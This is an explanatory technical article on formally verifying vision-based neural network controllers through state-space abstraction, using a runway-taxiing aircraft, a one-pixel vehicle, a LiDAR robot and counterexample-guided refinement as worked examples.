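# Formal verification of vision-based autonomous control systems through state-space abstraction

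## What is being verified, and why does a camera make it hard?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the system allows. Computer scientists first developed it for programs and digital hardware, and more recently researchers have tried to extend it to aircraft, cars and drones that steer by camera. In these vehicles, a neural network turns each image into a control action, which changes what the camera records next. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters that are fitted to example data during training. One way to get a proof is state-space abstraction, which means dividing the vehicle's possible situations into finitely many regions called cells and reasoning about each cell as a whole.

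### The loop

The field's usual example is an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on the centreline as it taxies down a runway. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built this example in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxies at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. For this purpose, two numbers describe the aircraft's state. The crosstrack position p is its distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and the heading error θ is the angle between its nose and the centreline.

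The loop has five parts. The environment is the runway with its markings, light and weather. The camera records an image of it. A perception network estimates p and θ from the image, a controller turns the estimates into a steering angle φ, and the vehicle dynamics carry the aircraft to its next state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the last two parts as equations:

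φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt the time step. If an aircraft is 2 m off the line and pointing straight down the runway, and the estimates are right, the controller sets φ to −1.48°, with angles in degrees. Over the next second the nose turns about 1.5° towards the line, and the aircraft is then moving inward at roughly 13 cm per second. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is 2 m off on the wrong side, the same equations steer it towards the edge.

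In general form, one step of the closed loop is

s′ = f(s, u(h(s, e)))

The camera h records an image in state s and surroundings e. The function u maps that image to an action, and here it consists of the perception network and the controller. In an "end-to-end" system, a single network does both jobs, but the notation is the same. The dynamics f then give the next state s′. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use nearly this form. Their e covers whatever changes the image without changing the state, including light, weather and the aircraft's distance down the runway, which p and θ leave out. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, omit e, in effect assuming that each state yields exactly one image.

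Because e can differ from step to step, one state has many possible successors. The reachable set R_t contains every state the system can be in after t steps from a given set I of starting states. It starts as R_0 = I, and R_{t+1} contains f(s, u(h(s, e))) for every s in R_t and every admissible e. Reachability analysis computes these sets for all initial states and "for all admissible inputs and parameters" (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*).

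The requirement to prove is usually a reach-avoid property: every run reaches a target region and touches no unsafe state on the way. Akinwande and colleagues state it over a fixed number of steps T, with a goal set G and unsafe states A(t) that may change with time:

- for every s in I there is a step t, no later than T, at which all states reachable from s lie in G;
- at every step t up to T, no state lies in both R_t and A(t).

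For taxiing, they let G be the whole state space, so only the second condition constrains the system, and they count every state more than 10 m from the centreline as unsafe. Katz and colleagues require the controller to bring the aircraft towards the middle of the runway as well as keep it on the runway. A proof holds only up to the horizon T, so one that covers 16 seconds of taxiing does not show that the aircraft meets the requirements after that.

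### Why simulation leaves the question open

Engineers mostly check such requirements by simulation. Each simulation computes the run that follows from one starting state and one sequence of surroundings. There are uncountably many possibilities, as the tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) points out, so no number of simulations can cover them all. For example, an aircraft can start at infinitely many positions between 1.50 m and 1.51 m off the line, and even if the runs from those two positions meet the requirement, a run from a position between them may not.

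Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of the taxiing aircraft, 100 in each of four cloud conditions. Each run began at a random time between 9 am and 3 pm, from a random position up to 5 m off the centreline and with a heading up to 20° off. After 20 seconds the average distance from the centreline was 0.287 m and the largest was 1.015 m. Even with no failures in 400 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 130 (three divided by 400) at 95 percent confidence, and that bound applies only to conditions drawn the same way.

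Reachability analysis achieves the effect of simulating every possible run by computing, at each step, the set of all states the system could occupy. This set can rarely be computed exactly, so the analysis uses an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the exact set may not include them. Showing that the system is unsafe requires a concrete failing run.

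### What a neural network verifier computes

Propagating a set of states through the control loop requires propagating a set of inputs through the network. A neural network verifier is a program that does this by computing bounds on the network's outputs that are guaranteed to hold for every input in the set.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. For example, a unit might compute 2x₁ + x₂ and pass the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If x₁ ranges over [0, 1] and x₂ over [2, 3], the smallest possible sum is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5. The ReLU changes neither, so the output lies in [2, 5]. If x₁ ranged over [−2, 1] instead, the sum would range over [−2, 5] and the output over [0, 5]. Two evaluations cover infinitely many inputs, and the same calculation can be repeated through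 a network, which is many such units in a row. The method is sound, meaning that the computed interval contains every output the network can produce on those inputs.

But the interval may also contain many values that can't occur. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), from which the unit above comes, gives the minimal example of a network that computes −x + x, which is always 0. With x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [−1, 0] to [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because it treats the two terms as independent even though both come from the same x.

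Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example in which this makes a proof fail. In their toy steering network, one hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The input x is the distance to another aircraft, in [4, 6], and y is its angle of approach, in [1, 5]. The output is the steering angle, which must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] for the first unit and [5, 11] for the second, hence [0, 22] for the output, so the proof fails. But the output can't reach 22, because that would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first unit and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Working with the formulas instead of the numbers simplifies the output to x + 2y, whose range is [6, 16], which proves the network safe. Splitting the range of y in half and treating each half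 separately also works. It gives [2, 20], which is wider than the true range but still within the limit.

Other verifiers avoid this looseness by encoding the network exactly as a system of constraints, but they take more computing time. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. By 2021, according to the textbook, exact methods had scaled to networks of around a hundred thousand ReLUs.

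### Controllers that read the state

If the controller receives p and θ directly from a perfect sensor, h(s, e) is just s, and the surroundings don't affect its input. One can then start with a box of states, use a network verifier to bound the actions over that box, apply the dynamics to get a new box that contains every possible next state, and repeat. Verisig, POLAR, ReachNN and NNV are tools for this kind of problem. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that Verisig has succeeded even on simulated race cars that steer by LiDAR, a laser range sensor.

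The bounds loosen over time because each step starts from the previous step's box. For example, when p ranges from 1 to 2 m and θ is zero, the steering law gives angles from −1.48° to −0.74°, with the stronger correction for the aircraft further out. But the next box also includes an aircraft 2 m out that received the weak correction. Later boxes must then include the successors of these states that cannot occur. Using smaller boxes reduces the problem, and this is usually practical with two state variables.

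### What changes with a camera

With the camera back in the system, the calculation stops at h. The dynamics have equations with a few measurable constants, but no comparable equation gives the brightness of each pixel from a position and a heading, because the picture also depends on the paint, the puddles, the skid marks and the angle of the sun. The set of images that a box of states could produce therefore cannot be calculated. Starting from the images does not help either, because, as Katz and colleagues observe, one would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

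Image size is a separate problem. The taxiing camera produces 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, while the state has only two. Julian and colleagues shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels before passing it to the network, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this among the simplifications that made the later verification work tractable. Even with 128 pixels, the input space is far too large to divide into boxes, because halving the range of each pixel makes 2¹²⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10³⁸, compared with 4 for two state variables.

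Boxes also fit images badly. When the aircraft shifts sideways, the bright centreline can move from one column of pixels to the next. A box that contains both pictures lets every pixel in both columns vary independently between dark and bright. So it also contains pictures with two lines, with no line, and with a line in scattered pieces, and a proof has to cover the controller's response to all of them. This is the −x + x problem again with a hundred or a hundred thousand terms, and it recurs at every step of the loop. In their experiments, Geng and colleagues traced most of the remaining over-approximation to the vision part.

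Faced with this, much of the verification community turned to a question that needs no model of the camera. Take one recorded image x and ask whether small changes to its pixels can alter the network's output much. Formally, the network f is locally robust at x if

every pixel of d is smaller in size than δ ⇒ |f(x + d) − f(x)| < ε

Verifiers can settle this question for networks of useful size, and the answer is worth having, but it does not establish where the vehicle will go. A network that returns the same steering angle for every image is perfectly robust, yet it will leave the runway at the first disturbance. The check also covers the wrong kind of image change. A shadow or a skid mark alters some pixels a great deal, and Katz and colleagues object that bounds on noise miss such variation.

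Small errors can also accumulate. Julian and colleagues took the controller that had done well in 400 simulations and used a search program to disturb its images. At each step, the program could push the network's output as far as possible in either direction without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.028, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, it found a sequence of 26 disturbances that took the aircraft from near the centreline to more than 10 m away. With a limit of 0.04, it needed only 11. It found no failing sequence at 0.027, but it could have missed one. Because the program chose disturbances to cause failure, the result doesn't estimate how often an aircraft would fail on a real runway. It does show that a robustness figure for single images cannot serve as a safety margin, because whether an error of a given size is tolerable depends on how the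 dynamics respond to a long run of such errors.

A proof about the vehicle therefore needs a substitute for h, and there are four main candidates. The first is to write the camera as geometric equations, which requires a scene simple enough to describe by its edges and surfaces. The second is to divide space into regions, each containing all positions from which the modelled camera records exactly the same image. The third is to train a generator, a second neural network that produces images from states, and verify the loop with the generator in it. The fourth is to leave out images and describe only the perception error, meaning how far the estimated state may lie from the true one, and then prove that the controller works for every estimate within that description.

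## How can a finite set of cells stand in for a continuous state space?

Whatever substitute is used for the camera, state-space abstraction replaces the loop's infinitely many states with a finite graph that a computer can search completely. Control engineers have used the method for over two decades, mostly on systems without a camera, where it is easiest to follow.

### Building the graph

1. Divide the state space into finitely many cells, so that every state lies in a cell.
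2. Draw an arrow from cell A to cell B whenever some state in A can move to some state in B in one step. If the surroundings e affect the step, one admissible e that produces the move is enough.
3. Mark every cell that contains a starting state as a starting cell, and every cell that contains an unsafe state as an unsafe cell.
4. Follow the arrows from the starting cells until they lead to no new cells. If the search meets no unsafe cell, the verdict is "proved safe".

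Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, draw such a graph for the system x′ = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, with five cells of width 0.2. Squaring the numbers in [0.2, 0.4) gives [0.04, 0.16), so the only arrow from this cell leads to [0, 0.2). Squaring the numbers in [0.6, 0.8) gives [0.36, 0.64), which overlaps three cells, so three arrows leave this cell. The whole graph has nine arrows. A cell can have several successors even though each state of the original system has exactly one, because the graph doesn't record where in the cell the system is.

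Suppose the runs start below 0.4 and every state from 0.8 up is unsafe. The starting cells are [0, 0.2) and [0.2, 0.4), and their only arrows lead to [0, 0.2). The search ends there because no arrow leads out of the two cells, and it has covered infinitely many runs for any number of steps.

Here the successors of a cell follow from squaring its endpoints. For more complicated dynamics, *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) gives a general method, which computes where the centre of the cell goes in one step, bounds how far from that point any other state of the cell can end up, and draws an arrow to every cell that the resulting box touches. If the control loop includes a neural network, a neural network verifier can supply the range of actions for the cell. The box may be larger than necessary, so the graph may contain arrows that no state follows. The computation has to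 err on the side of drawing too many arrows, because a missing arrow could lead to a false proof, while an extra one can only prevent a proof. Runs may also leave the region that the grid covers. The usual remedy is to treat everything outside as one additional cell that counts as unsafe.

### The soundness proof

The link between system and graph is a simulation relation. Relate a state s to a cell C when s lies in C. This is a simulation relation if it meets two conditions:

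- every state has a related cell;
- if s lies in C and can move to s′, then some cell C′ contains s′ and has an arrow from C.

Step 1 of the construction ensures the first condition and step 2 the second.

Now take any real run s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Let C₀ be a cell that contains s₀. Since s₀ moves to s₁, the second condition gives a cell C₁ that contains s₁ and has an arrow from C₀. Repeating this for each step gives a path C₀ → C₁ → … → C_T in the graph, with each s_t inside C_t. If some s_t were unsafe, C_t would contain an unsafe state, and the path would lead from a starting cell to an unsafe cell. So if no path from a starting cell meets an unsafe cell, no real run meets an unsafe state. ∎

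The argument does not depend on the shape of the cells or how the controller works internally. If step 2 uses a model of the camera instead of the real camera, the proof covers runs that use that model.

A reach-avoid property also requires every run to reach a target. The same correspondence proves this if every path from a starting cell enters a cell that lies wholly inside the target. Loops in the graph make this harder. In the squaring example, suppose the target is [0, 0.2) and runs start in [0.6, 0.8). This cell has an arrow to itself, because 0.79² is about 0.62, so the graph contains a path that stays there forever. Every real run leaves within two steps, because squaring 0.62 gives about 0.39. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports the same difficulty with a neural controller that steers a spacecraft to a docking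 point. The graph had loops even when the spacecraft always docked and the cells were small, mainly because of states with velocities near zero.

### A camera with one pixel

A minimal example with a camera has one state variable, a vehicle's offset x, which updates as x′ = x + u. The camera has one pixel, which is dark when x is below 1.5 and light otherwise. The controller sets u = +1 when the pixel is dark and u = −1 when it is light. Runs start in [0, 1), and states with x ≥ 2.5 are unsafe.

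With cells of width 1, the search from [0, 1) needs only three cells:

| Cell | Pixel | Next states | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | dark | [1, 2) | [1, 2) |
| [1, 2) | dark below 1.5, light from 1.5 | [2, 2.5) and [0.5, 1) | [2, 3) and [0, 1) |
| [2, 3) | light | [1, 2) | [1, 2) |

The cell [1, 2) has two arrows because the pixel changes partway through it. The cell [2, 3) counts as unsafe because it contains states from 2.5 up. The graph therefore has a path [0, 1) → [1, 2) → [2, 3) to an unsafe cell, so the search does not return "proved safe".

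### What smaller cells cost

Smaller cells generally make the graph more precise, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the taxiing aircraft's two variables give 100² = 10,000 cells. A drone described by its position and velocity in three dimensions has six variables, which give 100⁶, or a trillion cells. At one millisecond per cell, a neural network verifier would take 10 seconds for the aircraft and about 32 years for the drone.

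A better choice of cells can't remove this growth in general. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove a lower bound for deterministic systems that holds however one shapes the cells. They measure accuracy by comparing each run with all the runs that the graph allows from the same starting cell. The distortion D is the squared distance to the worst of these, averaged over the time steps and then over the starting states. For n state variables, the number of cells N must satisfy

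N ≥ (C/D)^(n/2)

where C depends on the dynamics, the length of the runs and n. D is a squared distance, so halving the tolerated distance divides D by four and multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ. That is a factor of 4 for the aircraft and 64 for the drone.

The bound concerns average accuracy over all starting states, which a safety proof may not need. A graph can be very coarse in regions from which no run gets near an unsafe state. The best choice of cells also depends on the dynamics. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer give the example of a system that settles towards a rest point, with an energy-like quantity falling by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Nested shells around that point work well as cells because each step moves the system at least one shell inward. With enough shells, the average distortion over long runs can be as small as one likes, and a uniform grid would be wasteful.

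Some methods use cells of unequal size to limit the exponential growth in the number of cells. *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells* (2024) presents a method that builds cells one at a time as the problem requires, instead of covering the whole state space with a grid in advance. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025), cells of several sizes also gave smaller graphs than a uniform grid. Both approaches help when only part of the state space needs fine cells, but the exponential growth remains when all of it does.

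### How the error accumulates

Cell size matters more in a long run than in a short one. Each time a path enters a cell, its exact position is lost, and it can continue from any state in the cell. For example, a vehicle that moves by x′ = x + 0.45 and starts in [0, 1) is in [4.5, 5.5) after ten steps. With cells of width 1, each cell has an arrow to itself and one to its right-hand neighbour. A path can therefore stay in the same cell for all ten steps or advance one cell at every step, so the graph's reachable set is [0, 11). With cells of width 0.1, a path advances four or five cells per step, and the reachable set after ten steps is [4, 6). This set still overshoots the true one by 0.05 per step at each end, so it would also become too large to be useful over a long enough run.

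A controller that steers the vehicle back towards a line counteracts this accumulation of error. If x′ = x/2, each step halves the existing error and adds at most one cell width at each end, so the error at each end never exceeds two cell widths. If the dynamics push nearby states apart, each step enlarges the existing error and adds more.

The same loss makes the boxes in reachability analysis looser at each step, a problem called the wrapping effect. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) counters it by splitting the boxes. The effect also arises in analysis that works backwards from the unsafe states. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), the errors compound because the method replaces the computed set with a box at every time step.

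### Between sampling instants

The graph describes the system only at the moments when the controller acts. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and decides every half second covers a metre between decisions. A wall 20 cm thick can lie entirely between two consecutive positions, in which case a run through the wall visits only safe cells. The soundness proof still holds, but it covers only the positions at decision times, so it doesn't rule out a collision between them.

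One fix is to enlarge the obstacles. If the robot travels at most v Δt between decisions, every point on its path lies within v Δt/2 of where it started or ended the step, so in the example it is enough to widen each obstacle by half a metre on all sides. Another fix is to compute all the states the robot passes through during the step and check them against the unsafe set. Both make the proof harder because they add states to avoid.

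Not every analysis checks the behaviour between samples. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that earlier abstractions built from sampled systems leave it out. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) requires safety only at sample times, on the grounds that violations between samples can be inconsequential when the sampling rate is high. That is reasonable for a controller that acts hundreds of times a second, but the taxiing aircraft moves about 1.7 m sideways between pictures when its nose is 20° off the runway's direction.

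### A robot with a laser scanner

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) is an early study that applied the whole construction to a neural network reading a rich sensor, in this case LiDAR. The robot moves in a flat workspace with polygonal obstacles. Its scanner sends out N laser beams, evenly spaced around a full circle, and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. A ReLU network turns the scan into a control action u, and the state then changes by the linear equation x′ = Ax + Bu. The aim is to find a set of starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle or the edge of the workspace.

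The scanner takes the place of h, and for this sensor h has a simple formula. Suppose a beam in direction c hits a straight wall, whose points z satisfy a·z = b. From position q, the beam meets the wall at q + rc, where r is the measured distance. Substituting this into the equation of the wall gives

r = (b − a·q) / (a·c)

This is an affine function of q (a linear function plus a constant). The formula requires c to stay fixed, so Sun and colleagues assume the robot never turns its scanner, as with a quadrotor that holds its heading. In the version published at the HSCC conference (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019), they also assume a scanner without noise, though they say the framework can accommodate bounded noise.

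The formula changes when the beam passes a corner and lands on another wall. To find where this happens, the algorithm draws a line from every corner backwards along each beam direction until the line hits something. These lines and the walls divide the workspace into regions. Within a region, each beam lands on the same wall, so the scan is an affine function of position. The scan can still take infinitely many values within a region, whereas image-invariant regions, which serve a similar purpose for cameras, require the image to stay exactly the same.

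Two of the state variables describe position. The algorithm divides the others, such as velocity, into intervals of length ε. Each cell of the abstraction combines one region with one interval for each of these other variables. With 1,000 regions and two velocity components divided into 20 intervals each, the abstraction would have 400,000 cells.

The algorithm first draws an arrow between every pair of cells, then deletes those it can rule out. For each pair, it uses a solver to check whether any state in the first cell produces a scan that makes the network choose an action that moves the robot into the second. The algorithm is cautious, deleting the arrow only if the solver proves that no such state exists and otherwise keeping it.

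The network is the hard part of each query because each ReLU can either pass its input on or output zero. Once that choice is fixed for every ReLU, all the equations are linear. One part of the solver proposes a complete set of choices, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the second part returns a small group of constraints that cannot hold together, which rules out every other proposal with the same conflict. Sun and colleagues speed this up by collecting such conflicts for each region in advance and by testing arrows into large groups of cells first, so that one negative answer can delete many arrows.

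Once the graph is complete, a backward search marks the cells that touch an obstacle, then every cell with an arrow into a marked cell, and continues until there are no more cells to mark. Every run that starts in an unmarked cell is safe for any number of steps. A marked cell may still contain safe starting states, so the unmarked region can be smaller than the true safe set. Sun and colleagues define a collision only by the robot's position at each time step, so a thin wall would need the widening described above.

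They timed the stages of the method on a computer with a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. Dividing a workspace with 12 corners into regions was fast:

| Laser beams | Regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37.1 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 86.6 |

These region counts rise roughly with the square of the number of beams, although Sun and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Quadratic growth is expected because k straight segments cross in at most k(k − 1)/2 points.

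The network took far longer. For one region and a network of 32 neurons in a single hidden layer, the solver took 2.8 seconds to find that only 11 of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of ReLU choices could occur. With 702 neurons, it took almost two and a half hours. Depth made the problem harder still, and a network with only 62 neurons in three hidden layers took three and a half hours. The time also depended on the region, ranging from 54 to 216 seconds across eight regions for a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons.

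The conflicts collected in this stage sped up the solver's checks of arrows. With them, a check on a two-layer network took from 0.1 seconds for 22 neurons to 194 seconds for 182. When the solver ran without the stored conflicts, only checks on the smallest network of each depth finished within an hour.

These times are for parts of the problem, and the preprint does not report a safe set computed for a complete robot. One check of the two-layer network with 82 neurons in total took 2.6 seconds. If each arrow takes that long to check, and position is the robot's whole state, a rough estimate for a workspace of 111 regions, which has 12,321 ordered pairs, is about nine hours. With 142,487 regions there are 20 billion pairs, and checking them one by one would take around 1,700 years. Testing groups of cells first would remove many of these checks, but the experiments do not measure how many.

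## What does it mean when a verifier cannot prove safety?

For the one-pixel vehicle, the search found a path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, so it could not return "proved safe". The vehicle may be safe or unsafe, and the graph alone can't show which, because a safe vehicle and an unsafe one can have exactly the same graph.

### Two vehicles with one graph

The vehicle still starts in [0, 1) and moves by +1 on a dark pixel and −1 on a light one, and states from 2.5 up are still unsafe. With the pixel switching at 1.5 as before, but cells of width 0.5 instead of 1, the graph is:

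| Cell | Pixel | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5) | dark | [1, 1.5) |
| [0.5, 1) | dark | [1.5, 2) |
| [1, 1.5) | dark | [2, 2.5) |
| [1.5, 2) | light | [0.5, 1) |
| [2, 2.5) | light | [1, 1.5) |

A search from the first two cells never leaves these five, and none of them contains an unsafe state. This proves the vehicle safe for any number of steps. The failing path in the coarser graph was therefore a spurious counterexample, a failing run of the abstraction that matches no run of the model. Runs of the model can enter the cell [2, 3), as in 0.2 to 1.2 to 2.2, but they reach only its safe half.

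Now suppose the camera is less sensitive and the pixel switches at 1.8. A vehicle that starts at 0.7 moves to 1.7, where the pixel is still dark, and then to 2.7, which is unsafe. One that starts at 0.9 moves to 1.9, where the pixel is light, then returns to 0.9 and repeats this forever. The failure from 0.7 is real, even though 0.9, which lies in the same cell at either width, is safe.

With cells of width 1, this faulty vehicle has the same graph as the safe one. The cell [1, 2) still has a dark part and a light part, so it still has arrows to [2, 3) and [0, 1), and the arrows of the other two cells don't change. Any procedure that uses only this graph must therefore produce the same result for both vehicles.

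### The three verdicts

The soundness proof shows that if no path in the graph fails, no run of the model fails. It does not prove the converse, so a failing path does not by itself show that a run of the model can fail.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) that if the abstraction satisfies a requirement on every run, such as a reach-avoid property, the real system does too. They show that the converse can fail with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow and must always return to red. If green and yellow share one cell, "go", that cell has an arrow to itself because green can change to yellow. The graph then has a path that stays in "go" forever, although the real light turns red every third step.

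A verifier can therefore end in one of three positions:

- **Proved safe:** a proof covers every run of the model.
- **Shown unsafe:** a concrete run of the model fails. Such a run consists of a starting state and, if the surroundings e affect the image, a value of e for each step.
- **Undecided:** the verifier has found neither a proof nor a failing run.

All three results concern the model and don't establish how well it matches the real vehicle. A system with many starting cells is "proved safe" only if every cell has a proof, but it is "shown unsafe" if even one run fails. A system shown unsafe can still have large regions of starting states that are proved safe.

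Conservative verification uses only over-approximation, so it can either prove a system safe or leave the question undecided. Some tools nevertheless report "unsafe" in the undecided case. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues note that an "unsafe" verdict from Santa Cruz and Shoukry's *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for verifying neural networks that land aircraft by camera, does not necessarily mean that the system is unsafe. Their own tool, CamVerif, reports "unsafe" only after confirming that the vehicle can collide with something in the modelled scene. The meaning of a published "unsafe" result therefore depends on whether the tool checks possible violations against the model.

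### Tracing a failing path back to the model

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced a procedure for checking such alarms and removing the spurious ones, called counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Search the graph for a failing path. If there is none, the system is proved safe.
2. Follow the path in the model. Start with all starting states in the first cell, compute their successors, keep only those in the second cell, and continue in this way to the end of the path.
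3. If an unsafe state remains at the end, a real run follows the path and fails, so the system is shown unsafe.
4. Otherwise the path is spurious. Split a cell so that the path disappears from the graph, and return to step 1.

Their example has 12 states in four cells, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and the alarm is a path through the cells in that order. The procedure finds that runs along this path can reach all three states in the second cell but only state 9 in the third, and 9 has no successor in the fourth. The arrow from the third cell to the fourth comes from state 7, which no run along this path reaches. The alarm arose because 7 and 9 share a cell, so any split that separates them removes it, whichever side state 8 goes on.

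For the one-pixel vehicle with the switch at 1.5, the procedure starts with [0, 1), moves to [1, 2), and then keeps [2, 2.5), since only the states below 1.5 continue to the third cell. None of these states is unsafe, so the alarm is spurious. Splitting [2, 3) at 2.5 removes it, and the next search proves safety by visiting only three cells, [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 2.5). Halving every cell needed five. If the switch is at 1.8 instead, the same steps leave [2, 2.8), which includes unsafe states, and the verdict is "shown unsafe".

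A solver can also check the whole path at once. A run from x follows the failing path and ends in an unsafe state if

x + 1 < c and x + 2 ≥ 2.5

where c is the offset at which the pixel switches. For c = 1.5, this requires x < 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. For c = 1.8, it holds for every x from 0.5 up to but not including 0.8.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new cells is NP-hard, so their tool uses a faster method that may create more cells than necessary. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements. Two other verifiers failed on the design, while theirs needed three refinement steps and found a previously unknown bug.

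### Refinement with continuous states

A processor has finitely many states, so refinement must end. Every split makes some cell smaller, and a cell with one state cannot be split further. Given enough time, the procedure therefore either proves the requirement or finds a real violation. This makes it complete for finite-state systems, provided that violations of the requirement are paths or loops.

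A vehicle has infinitely many states, so refinement is no longer guaranteed to stop. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues adapted the procedure to systems with continuous variables in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*. They note that it may never stop, because there may be no finite graph that settles the question. A poor way of splitting cells can also prevent it from stopping. Consider x′ = x/2 with runs that start in [0.5, 1), where the states x ≤ 0 are unsafe. Every run stays positive, so the system is safe. But if refinement only halves cells of the form [a, b), there is always a cell [0, w) that contains the unsafe state 0 and that every run eventually enters. Refinement would stop at once if the state 0 had its own cell. It would also stop if there were some distance between the runs and the unsafe states. For example, if only x ≤ −0.1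 were unsafe, [0, w) would contain no unsafe state.

More exact computation doesn't always help either. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues show this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. The goal is to turn the string MI into MU by adding a U after a final I, doubling everything after the initial M, replacing III with U, or deleting UU. Refinement with the exact successors of each set of strings never ends. An abstraction that records only the remainder when the number of I's is divided by three solves the puzzle with three cells. The remainder starts at 1, doubling turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, and the other rules leave it unchanged, so it never becomes 0. MU has no I's and therefore a remainder of 0, so the rules cannot produce it.

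Their main example is closer to a vehicle with a camera, although its controller detects the road's edges directly. A car drives at speed 2 on a road that extends 1 unit to either side of the centreline, with a canal 2 units from the centreline. When the car crosses an edge, the controller turns it back at a fixed 45° per unit of time. The initial graph has roughly one cell for each controller mode, such as driving ahead or correcting on the left border. It contains the failing path "ahead → left border → canal".

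The analysis uses a fast, crude method and a slower, more precise one. The crude method can't exclude the first arrow, because the car may start at the edge. The precise method then computes which border states the car can reach when it first leaves the road, and gives these states their own cell. From this smaller cell, even the crude method shows that the car can't reach the canal, so the procedure deletes the second arrow. A direct calculation agrees with this result. A car that leaves the road at 45°, the steepest initial angle, drifts about 0.75 units past the edge before it is parallel to the road again, and the canal is 1 unit past the edge.

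Step 2 of the procedure is difficult for a continuous system because the verifier usually has to over-approximate the successor sets. If no states remain at some point on the path, the alarm is certainly spurious. If an unsafe state remains at the end, the alarm is unresolved, because that state may be unreachable in the real system. This happens easily with a camera in the loop, since the bounds on the network's output over a set of images are often loose.

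### When an alarm is real

Confirming an alarm requires different evidence from proving safety. *Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) therefore distinguishes two meanings of "sound". An abstraction is sound for verification if whatever it proves also holds in the original system, and sound for finding errors if every error in the abstraction also exists in the original. An over-approximation meets only the verification condition. There are three main ways to establish that an alarm is real.

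An unsafe state in the last computed set belongs to a real run if every set along the path contains only states that real runs reach. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, compute exact sets using image-invariant regions. The image is the same throughout such a region, so the network's output is too, and in their model that output alone determines the vehicle's velocity. The whole region therefore moves without changing shape, and its successors are known exactly. An under-approximation, which may omit some true successors but includes no false ones, also works. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues suggest using one for alarms that their main method cannot remove.

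**Every state in the cell follows the path.** In the faulty one-pixel vehicle, the cell [0.5, 1) doesn't meet this condition, because 0.9 turns back. But if the cell is split at 0.8, every state in [0.5, 0.8) moves to [1.5, 1.8) and then to [2.5, 2.8), so the failure is real from any of those starting states. A similar argument works backwards without a split. At least one state in [1.5, 2) moves to an unsafe state, and every state in [1.5, 2) comes from some state in [0.5, 1), so some starting state in [0.5, 1) must lead to an unsafe state.

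**Somebody has replayed a concrete run.** Computing 0.7 → 1.7 → 2.7 takes two additions and confirms the failure. For a camera system, a replay means generating the image at each step, passing it through the network and applying the dynamics. Rounding errors can matter if the run barely touches the unsafe set, so Akinwande and colleagues recompute each failing run at higher precision before accepting it. But a replay that stays safe doesn't show that the alarm was spurious, because another state in the cell may fail. Finding a starting state that fails is a search problem with its own methods.

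Charlton and Huth list similar approaches from software verification: searching for a concrete run, using a solver to check whether the path is feasible, and adding transitions that every state in a cell must follow.

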